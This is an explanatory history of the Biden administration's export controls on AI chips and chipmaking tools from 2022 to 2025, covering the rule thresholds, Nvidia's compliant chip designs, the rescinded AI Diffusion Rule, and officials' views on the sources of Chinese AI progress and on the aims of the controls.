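# Biden administration officials on chip controls and the sources of Chinese AI progress

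## What did the Biden administration's chip controls restrict?

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the Biden administration issued four rounds of export controls on the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Export controls forbid selling listed items abroad or require a government license to do so. The first three rounds barred China from buying the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment and expert help it would need to make them. The fourth round set licensing terms for AI chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration withdrew it four months later, before any exporter had to comply.

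### The supply chain and the people who decided

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers. Nearly all of that work is simple arithmetic that many small processors can do at the same time. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), packs thousands of these processors onto one piece of silicon. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them. Training speed then also depends on how fast data moves between chips and how fast memory supplies data to each chip. Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, therefore comes from physical chips that have to be manufactured and shipped, so a government can count them and block shipments.

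Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that quickly supplies data to an AI chip's processors. Chip factories rely on tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

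Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set the policy's direction through the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates the departments on security matters. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, had the legal power to restrict exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under Alan Estevez, wrote and enforced the rules.

These officials inherited most of their legal tools from the first Trump administration. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan, so in 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because it uses American tools and software. The Trump administration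 also pressed the Dutch government to withhold the license ASML needed to ship EUV machines to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. Biden's officials extended the use of these tools beyond Huawei and EUV machines to China as a whole.

### October 2022: chips and the tools to make them

In late August 2022 the government told Nvidia and AMD that they would need a license to export certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The general rule followed on October 7. Under *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip needed a license for China if it both reached a processing score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption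 of denial", which in practice meant a ban.

The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. BIS later named this measure total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking faster merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip when the decade began, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Either way the score is the same:

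624 × 8 = 312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Both thresholds were therefore at or just below the A100's specifications, so the controls restricted the A100 and any chip that matched or exceeded it.

BIS also required a license for items going into any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops (100 million billion high-precision operations per second), and it extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centers, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

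The other half of the rule dealt with chipmaking. BIS put certain advanced tools on its control list. It also required a license for any US item, listed or not, that a seller knew would go to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds for such a factory:

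- logic chips (processors) with three-dimensional transistors at the 16 or 14 nanometer generation or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometers or below;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide case by case on applications for factories in China owned by foreign multinationals. American citizens and residents also needed a license to help any such factory, for instance by servicing its machines, even if the machines contained nothing American.

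The official reason for the controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. Earlier controls had mostly depended on the seller knowing that a product was for a forbidden use. BIS argued that civil-military fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces, had made this hard to know, so the new rule covered every buyer in China. BIS also objected to indigenization, the replacement of imported technology with domestic technology, and wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself run against US interests.

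The military rationale for so broad a rule is debatable. One member of the public wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips that China already makes. BIS replied a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It granted that some weapons do not need the best chips, but held that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. This is a reason to keep advanced chips from weapons laboratories, but it justifies banning sales to a Chinese internet company only if one also accepts the argument about civil-military fusion.

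### Japan and the Netherlands

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the restrictions on tools effective the day it released them because, it said, a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. But Chinese factories could still buy any substitutes that Tokyo Electron or ASML made without enough American content to fall under US law.

American officials reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023, but the three governments never published its terms. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect that July. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the generation below EUV. After the American rule, Chinese factories therefore had nine to eleven months to buy Japanese and Dutch tools, longer than the delay BIS had called too risky.

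### October 2023: closing the gaps

Nvidia had meanwhile found a legal way to keep selling. A chip needed a license only if it met both tests, so Nvidia designed chips that failed one. It released the A800 for the Chinese market, with the A100's full processing power but a link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor, and called the result the H800. A slower link makes a large cluster less efficient, but engineers can partly work around it. BIS concluded that chips that didn't meet the 2022 tests could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

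In the 2023 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test. (One of the agency's replies to public comments in the same document states that it kept the test, but the new thresholds do not include it, and the press statement confirms the removal.) In its place BIS introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the power of a banned chip from a larger number of small ones. For data center chips the rule created two tiers:

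- A chip fell in the upper tier, with a presumption of denial for China, if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its density 5.92 or more.
- A chip fell in the lower tier if its TPP was from 2,400 up to 4,800 and its density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Here the seller had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to let the sale go ahead or require a license.

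The A800 and H800 immediately fell into the upper tier. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 still falls into the lower tier if its density is 3.2 or more, but the H20's density is about 2.9. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with much of its processing power disabled.

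| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | License |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Free |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but Nvidia could give it the H100's full link speed because the link test was gone. Nvidia also added fast memory, which neither rule limited. As a result, the H20 was weak for training models but fairly good for running them.

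The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also concerned by reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), selling restricted chips anywhere in the world now required a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to some other countries, through which chips might reach China, also required a license, though BIS expected to approve most of them. Chinese companies could still pay foreign cloud providers for time on chips they could not buy, and BIS only asked for comments on this practice.

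A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls. The bureau also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List.

Raimondo told reporters that the goal had not changed and that the controls protected technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). But the emphasis had shifted somewhat. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security had written mostly about supercomputers and weapons design, with AI as one use among several. By 2023 it was naming the most advanced AI models as the danger, because they could improve weapons, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions.

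### December 2024: memory and more tools

The first two rounds of controls restricted finished AI chips but not the high-bandwidth memory used in them. A Chinese company such as Huawei could design its own processor, have it made in China, and pair it with memory bought from South Korea. Chinese memory makers could not yet supply equivalent memory in large quantities.

On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory with a data speed above two gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a threshold that all such memory then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The restriction did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20, so Nvidia could continue selling that chip.

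The same package restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 names to the Entity List, mostly Chinese chip factories, toolmakers and investment firms. A new foreign direct product rule covered chipmaking tools that American and other companies built in third countries. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Raimondo said the purpose was to impair China's ability to domestically produce advanced technologies that threaten US security. Of the four rounds, this one focused most directly on Chinese chipmaking rather than Chinese purchases of chips.

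### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but exempted friendly buyers. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained that advanced models could help hostile states and even non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, but could also bring large economic and social benefits in the hands of trusted users. BIS therefore wanted chips to spread, but under American conditions. The rule also addressed a gap in earlier controls, since chips sold legally to a third country could be sent on to China or used remotely by Chinese companies.

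The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive chips in any of those places without a license after signing a one-time certification. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between.

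Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and refuse licenses beyond it. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap works out at:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The law firm Perkins Coie gives the same rough figure in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double that limit to about 100,000. A buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Large cloud companies could apply for standing approval to build data centers abroad, in return for meeting security standards and limiting how much of their computing power they placed in the middle group.

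The rule also restricted model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers had not published the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It would presume denial for recipients based outside the favored group. Open models were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if it had taken fewer operations to train than it would take to match the best published model, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models advanced. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on restricted chips. Cloud providers that helped outsiders train a model whose weights were restricted were to ask whether the customer planned to export it, which partly addressed the rental problem that BIS had left open in 2023.

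Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, immediately called the rule misguided and said that officials had drafted it in secret. He argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers, do nothing for American security, and weaken the US lead by shutting American companies out of markets. Nvidia stood to lose sales, which is a reason to discount its view of the security benefit somewhat, but its point about markets did not depend on its interests. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technology in Biden's Pentagon, described the rule as a trade-off between diversion and lost markets. Looser terms for third countries make it easier for chips to leak to China, while tighter terms lose American companies customers and give those customers a reason to look for another supplier. How much the risk to markets matters depends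 on whether China can make enough good AI chips to export, and in January 2025 it could not meet its own demand.

BIS had given exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, under President Donald Trump, the agency announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and insult friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 stayed in place, although the new administration later allowed some chip sales to China that Biden's officials had blocked.

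## Where did officials think Chinese AI progress came from?

Biden administration officials thought Chinese AI developers relied heavily on legally obtained hardware, both American chips and chips that Chinese factories made with American, Dutch and Japanese tools. They also complained of theft and pointed to the Chinese state's funding and direction. They said much less in public about the ability of China's own engineers until they left office.

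### Keeping China dependent

Much of the thinking behind the chip controls came from one research group, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with risks from advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all studied technology and security there before they and Matheny joined the Biden White House, according to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

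Chhabra worked with Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues on *Agile Alliances* (2020). WIRED quotes its recommendation that the United States and its allies agree on terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. Two months later, Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) proposed a fuller strategy of denying China chipmaking tools while continuing to sell it chips.

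Their argument started with equipment, which makes up as much as 80 percent of the cost of a chip factory. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 percent of the market, and China made about 2 percent of the world supply. If the three governments stopped exports, China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced factories, and its companies would have to keep importing advanced chips. The democracies that made those chips could then sell them for peaceful commercial use and refuse them to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. Khan and Flynn estimated that losing the equipment would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted by quality, from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

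They wanted chip sales to continue because a Chinese company that couldn't buy from abroad would buy from a Chinese factory, and the extra business would help that factory improve. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* set out the same goal of keeping China dependent on imports of advanced chips, especially the processors that run AI.

Buchanan (2020) linked chips to AI in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, which described machine learning as a combination of computing power, algorithms and data. That summer he also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policymakers were paying too much attention to data and too little to computing power. The difference matters for export controls because Washington can do little to stop China from collecting its own data. If computing power matters most, Chinese progress depends on chips that China mostly has to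 import.

The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also called for the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Congress had created the commission, and Matheny sat on it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the report, later joined the group designing the controls.

### From selling chips to withholding them

The dependence strategy allowed Chinese developers to keep buying the best American chips. It was safe only if the US government could tell peaceful buyers from military ones and if the peaceful uses of AI chips stayed fairly harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in October 2022 that civil-military fusion had made it hard to tell the buyers apart.

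Members of the incoming team were already losing confidence in that assumption. One former official told WIRED that work on keeping tools out of China began as early as the presidential transition. But in 2021, some officials decided that dependence was no longer enough and that they should build support for cutting off the chips too. Some did so with artificial general intelligence in mind, meaning AI that surpasses people in all intellectual fields. Others worried about automated hacking, engineered pathogens, or a Chinese supercomputer that had reportedly helped design hypersonic missiles.

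Many of them expected AI progress to depend heavily on computing power. Researchers had found that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more of it, a pattern called scaling laws. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that a 2020 paper on these laws and OpenAI's GPT-3 model that May had convinced him and others who were about to join the administration of this. McGuire similarly says in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the scaling laws would hold, making chips far more important.

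If that theory is right, the case for selling chips is much weaker. Each shipment lets Chinese developers train better models straight away. Their dependence on the chips gives Washington leverage over future purchases, but refusing the next shipment wouldn't take away the models they have already trained.

Chhabra also objected that China would not stay dependent anyway. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, from September 2025, he argued that relying on American technology had looked too risky to Beijing ever since the first Trump administration acted against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. He challenged his interviewer to name a sector in which keeping China dependent on American products had worked. He said this after leaving office, with about four more years of evidence than officials had in 2021, so his argument may be somewhat tidier than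 theirs was then.

As Khan and Flynn had foreseen, the change also helped Chinese chipmakers, who faced weaker foreign competition in their large home market once American companies could no longer sell their best chips there. The administration was relying on its controls on chipmaking tools to stop Chinese chipmakers from supplying that market.

Officials also thought China benefited from American money and expertise. Chhabra, then the National Security Council's senior director for technology, spoke about this at Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a week before the first chip rule. He said export controls covered designs and products but didn't stop experienced American investors from helping a Chinese company develop and scale its own technology. He called this "technology acceleration" and said these investors' backing also encouraged others to invest. This was part of his case for restricting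 American investment in China.

### Theft and smuggling

Sullivan raised theft in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. One of the four parts of his technology strategy was protecting American advantages, which included stopping competitors from stealing intellectual property. He said competitors were using "increasingly sophisticated means to illicitly acquire sensitive technologies, information, and know-how".

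Sullivan spoke in fairly general terms in this passage, without naming China, giving an example, or saying that stolen technology explained Chinese progress in AI. He argued separately for export controls, saying the United States needed a longer lead in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He pointed to stronger cybersecurity as protection against theft. The speech therefore shows that theft worried the White House, but not that it was the reason for the chip ban.

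The more specific accusation concerns chipmaking. Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had needed billions of dollars' worth of stolen Taiwanese intellectual property to get as far as it had, along with perhaps a thousand engineers whom Chinese companies had lured from Taiwan's chip industry. Even with this help and heavy subsidies, they wrote, SMIC could make only a small number of 14 nanometer chips, a generation they put half a decade behind the leaders. Their account of chipmaking explains little about how Chinese researchers came to build good AI models.

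Smuggling became a bigger worry once the controls existed. At the December 2024 CSIS event *International AI Policy*, CSIS's Gregory Allen asked Buchanan about press reports that chips were being smuggled into China on a large scale and that TSMC had made AI chips for Huawei. Buchanan, by then the White House special adviser on AI, declined to discuss particular cases, but he accepted that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy and said the government had to keep acting on the problem. His concern fits the theory that a lack of hardware held back Chinese developers, since a smuggled Nvidia chip provides the same computing power as one bought legally.

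### The Chinese state

In the same September 2022 speech, Sullivan described a competitor "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking American technology. Chhabra later told ChinaTalk how China uses those resources, summing up the pattern as "buy it until you can make it". In his account, Chinese companies import a technology while they learn to produce it, and then push the American supplier out of the Chinese market. They then use subsidies and large-scale production to go after the supplier's customers elsewhere. Chhabra thought there was almost no chance of stopping China from doing this in AI hardware, and that the useful question was what the United States could do in the meantime.

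The subsidies in chipmaking were large. Khan and Flynn reported that the Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years, and that SMIC's subsidies from 2014 to 2018 equaled more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 percent for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. But they doubted that the subsidies would succeed. Subsidized Chinese firms had struggled with productivity and profits, and little of the spending had gone to the toolmakers on which the rest of the industry depended. One state fund spent 65 percent of its first $12.7 billion on chip factories and 8 percent on equipment and materials.

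Six years later, Sullivan (2026) expressed a higher opinion of the Chinese system in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He described a state that pays for fierce competition, accepts that most of the companies will fail, and ends up with a few that can dominate a world market, though he granted that this wastes a great deal of capital. His main example is batteries, where China now makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion supply, so the essay doesn't really contradict what Khan and Flynn wrote about chips. He also argued that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before anyone in Washington considered the controls. The spending plans that Khan and Flynn described in April 2020 support this, at least for the controls that Biden introduced.

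Officials cited civil-military fusion more to explain why they worried about commercial AI than to explain how Chinese companies had become good at it. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that open resistance from Chinese technology companies had ended when Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Since then, he said, it had been safe to assume that the military and intelligence services would get any civilian technology they could use. Cloud companies already provided them with computing and cybersecurity services, and he expected these companies to provide AI as well. Sullivan wrote in 2026 that China has no meaningful separation between the civilian and military realms.

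Buchanan was less certain, at least after leaving office. He told ChinaTalk that people usually assume the Chinese state works with private companies more easily than the American government does, but that he would love to know how true this is in practice. He wondered how closely Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek worked with the state or the military, and how much independence they had gained. Buchanan helped design the chip controls, and the case for banning sales to every Chinese company depends partly on the answer.

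### Engineers and distillation

In the September 2025 interview, Chhabra said that a country needs power, talent and chips to reach the frontier of AI. He said China had "incredibly talented AI engineers", electricity and capital, but lacked hardware. He therefore thought the controls should be judged by where China would be if it had the chips too. In that case, he said, the United States would face a much tighter race.

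By then Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls. His account suits his employer and makes the controls he helped design look well targeted. It may still be right, but these interests are reasons to look for earlier evidence.

Sullivan said on CNN's *Amanpour* in February 2026 that the US government had been following the Chinese company DeepSeek for "well more than a year" before it surprised much of the world at the start of 2025 with a model closer to the American ones than most people expected. He said his staff had regularly sent him memos about the company's serious and impressive work. If he remembers correctly, officials were watching DeepSeek by 2023 or very early 2024. They would then have known, with at least a year of Biden's term left, that a Chinese laboratory was doing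 strong work of its own. This evidence is Sullivan's recollection of the memos, offered after DeepSeek had become famous, and I would put more weight on the memos themselves.

In the same interview, Sullivan named distillation as another source of Chinese progress. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. Sullivan described it more loosely as examining and testing a released American model, then quickly following with something close to it. He said American laboratories considered it a big problem and that DeepSeek was not the only Chinese company doing it. Chhabra had also told ChinaTalk that distillation is hard to detect, and harder still when a customer sends a model a high volume of requests. He gave this as one reason for Anthropic's decision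 to stop serving Chinese-owned companies based in other countries.

Distillation is hard to classify as either theft or domestic ability, because Chinese developers need both access to an American model and engineers who can turn its answers into a good model. A chip ban can't prevent distillation, because all the developers need from the American model is its answers, which they get over the internet.

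In a *Foreign Affairs* essay published a few months after the interview, Sullivan wrote that American policy had for decades treated China as a "copycat" that was good at imitating, behind in innovation and ultimately dependent on Western technology. He concluded that this assumption had not proved true. He was writing about technology in general, and he didn't say whether he or his colleagues had shared the assumption in 2021. In the same essay he called America's advantage in computing one of the most decisive it has, so he still thought China was behind on advanced chips. The two views are compatible, because a country may lead the world in batteries while importing its best processors.

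### What the ban implies about officials' beliefs

The chip controls fit the view that Chhabra described in 2025. A ban on lawful sales does the most damage to a country that already has good engineers and enough money and electricity, because chips are then what it lacks. The ban would have been an odd response if officials had thought theft was China's main route to advanced AI, since it does nothing to stop a hacker from copying a chip design. The controls therefore don't imply that officials thought China could advance only by stealing or copying.

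The chip ban shows where officials thought they had leverage, but it is only weak evidence of what they thought about Chinese talent. At the CSIS event, Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had focused on computing power partly because the United States and its partners had an extraordinarily strong position there. Chhabra had given Brookings a similar rule in 2022, saying that controls should target technologies that are hard to reproduce, since there is no point in restricting something China could replicate overnight. Officials following this rule would have chosen chips whether they thought Chinese AI researchers were brilliant or mediocre.

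Officials' statements in office give moderate support to the more generous reading. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan said that China was "doubling down on its STEM talent production", and he took its resources and determination seriously. Two weeks later, Chhabra worried that American investors would speed up technologies that Chinese companies were already developing. In December 2024, Buchanan listed "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own" among the administration's priorities, which implies that he thought they might be able to.

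But these remarks are scattered, and none goes as far as Chhabra's later claim that China had everything except the hardware. The text of the rules doesn't settle the matter either. Officials wrote it to meet legal requirements, and as Allen pointed out to Buchanan, the law did not require them to give every reason they had. When Allen asked whether officials had been thinking about the most advanced AI models in 2022, Buchanan spoke only for himself. He said he was already convinced that AI and computing power were important before he joined the government, and his 2020 papers confirm this. I know of no comparable early statement from him or the others about the quality of Chinese AI researchers.

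Some caution about the later interviews is therefore sensible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy, and warned that such people may describe themselves in somewhat self-aggrandizing ways. Former officials speaking after 2025 also knew about DeepSeek's success, and saying that China had always had the talent makes it look as if they expected that success.

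My best guess is that the officials closest to the policy thought Chinese AI researchers were capable, and said so more plainly once events had made it obvious. They were more doubtful about Chinese chipmaking. In 2020, Khan and Flynn gave four reasons why China would struggle to build its own chipmaking tools, including a lack of engineers with the necessary experience. Chhabra told Brookings in 2022 that reproducing such tools was possible, but would be very expensive and take quite a bit of time.

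## Did officials want to hold China back or only to stay ahead?

Biden's officials tried to slow China's progress in advanced chips so that the United States would stay ahead in AI. They denied wanting to hold back the Chinese economy as a whole. Officials disagreed about how much to restrict and how much a few years of delay would be worth.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

For years the United States had used a sliding scale, which meant staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. As American technology improved, companies could sell rivals better products too. Sullivan (2022) abandoned this approach in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

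The Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy attributes the change to how developers train AI. They can connect many older chips to match the computing power of fewer new ones, so a rival two generations behind could make up much of the difference by buying more chips. Under a fixed limit, unlike a sliding one, the gap grows whenever American chips improve. For example, the H100, which Nvidia was about to mass-produce, already had three times the processing power the 2022 limit allowed.

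A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Sullivan's speech dealt with both, beginning with research funding and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. But he made the remark about the lead while discussing export controls, which widen a lead mainly by slowing the rival. He then praised the controls on Russia for showing that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, weaken their armed forces.

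That passage was about Russia, so it doesn't prove what he intended for China. The Carnegie Endowment's account is more direct, reporting that National Security Council (NSC) officials thought the need to slow China's technological progress was urgent enough to outweigh the likely diplomatic damage.

### A small yard

By October 2022 Sullivan was also using the phrase "small yard, high fence", which became famous after he spoke at the Brookings Institution in April 2023. The yard is the set of technologies that the government restricts, and the fence is how strictly it restricts them. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, proposed a similar approach in April 2010, which would make it harder for rogue states and terrorists to get critical technologies and easier to transfer them to allies, according to *Official Explains Need for Export-control Reform* (2010). Sullivan's version applied to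 China, one of America's largest trading partners.

He returned to the subject in October 2024, in Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024), and listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

- Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a clear advantage that competitors will try hard to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
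- Can competitors quickly find substitutes, either at home or in third countries?
- How broad a coalition could Washington build and sustain around the control?

These questions cover whether a technology matters for security and whether a control would work, but not how much ordinary economic activity the control would prevent. Sullivan addressed that more generally, saying he wanted "de-risking, not decoupling" and a substantial trading relationship. He also said that earlier policies built on changing China had failed.

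In a March 2026 interview, The Wire China asked him how a small yard fitted with the largest possible lead. He answered that the yard contains only a few technologies with serious national security uses, and that inside it the United States should not settle for selling chips one generation behind its best. China could still buy many other chips for games, electronics and other commercial uses. On this account the two ideas are consistent, because the small yard refers to how many technologies the government restricts and the largest possible lead to how severely it restricts them.

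But Sullivan also said that officials in 2022 were already convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that computing power was central to it. If they were right, restricting even the few products in the yard would have very large effects. As Biden was leaving office, CNAS (2024) made the related criticism that the administration's aims of transforming technology competition and not upending the global economic order were "inherently in conflict". Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard gradually spread over large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. A former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that even inside the administration, "small yard, high fence" meant "too many things to too many people".

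Sullivan told The Wire China that the slogan was partly meant to communicate restraint to Beijing, so that China would be careful about retaliating. China did restrict exports of the metals gallium and germanium, but he considered this manageable. His explanation is plausible, but it means officials had a diplomatic reason to call the controls narrow, whatever they privately hoped to achieve.

### What officials said in private

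Accounts of the private discussions are mostly anonymous and date from after Biden's term. In 2025 The Wire China reported that Biden had told his team to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical" with the chip controls. Four people recalled an instruction to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. The instructions are compatible, since a narrow restriction can do great damage if the target depends on what is restricted. Doug O'Laughlin of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis called the result "a strangling".

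WIRED reported in August 2025 that some officials feared artificial general intelligence, and also feared that a powerful AI system could help build better ones, so that a small lead would compound and leave other countries far behind. For anyone who believed this, holding China back and staying ahead were almost the same goal, because the important thing was to build such a system first, and a year's delay for China was worth about as much as a year's gain for the United States.

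Sullivan seems to have been less attached to this theory. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said he had trouble grasping ideas like recursive self-improvement. But he treated transformative AI within a couple of years as a distinct possibility that policy had to allow for. Estevez, the head of BIS, had a simpler reason that didn't depend on any breakthrough. He told WIRED that military planners would always rather face an adversary that was behind in technology.

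The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, also asked Sullivan about a proposal by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to use the lead gained from export controls to persuade China to give up competing with democracies. Labenz thought this amounted to regime change. Sullivan said that regime change should not be a goal of American policy and that the United States had to deal with the Chinese government as it is. None of the former officials' accounts contradicts him on this.

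### Would the controls deny China an AI doctor?

Labenz's main objection was that the case for the controls kept expanding. At first, as he understood it, supporters wanted to deny China cutting-edge military uses of AI. Then they wanted to stop it from building the most advanced models. By 2025 a prominent analyst hoped the United States could at least run ten times as many AI workers as China. That last goal concerns the size of the whole economy, and Labenz asked why an ordinary Chinese person shouldn't conclude that America was trying to take away "my AI doctor".

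Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, went further, telling The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He said the Chinese military would get the computing power it needed whether or not Nvidia could sell its H20 chip in China, so the controls were really about consumer and business uses of AI. This argument is serious because a government can supply its armed forces first when chips are scarce, leaving most of the shortage to fall on everyone else.

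Beijing describes the controls as containment. In spring 2024, Xi Jinping warned Biden that he would not "sit back and watch" if Washington kept trying to stall China's technological development, according to Slashdot's *Who's Winning America's 'Tech War' With China?*, which summarizes a WIRED article.

Sullivan acknowledged to Labenz that the dual-use problem is real, because the same chips serve weapons programs, science and medicine. But he said Washington had no way to enforce a promise to use the chips only for peaceful purposes, given civil-military fusion and the close ties between Chinese technology companies and the military. He said the United States was "absolutely not" trying to deny China AI doctors, and he didn't expect the controls to have that effect.

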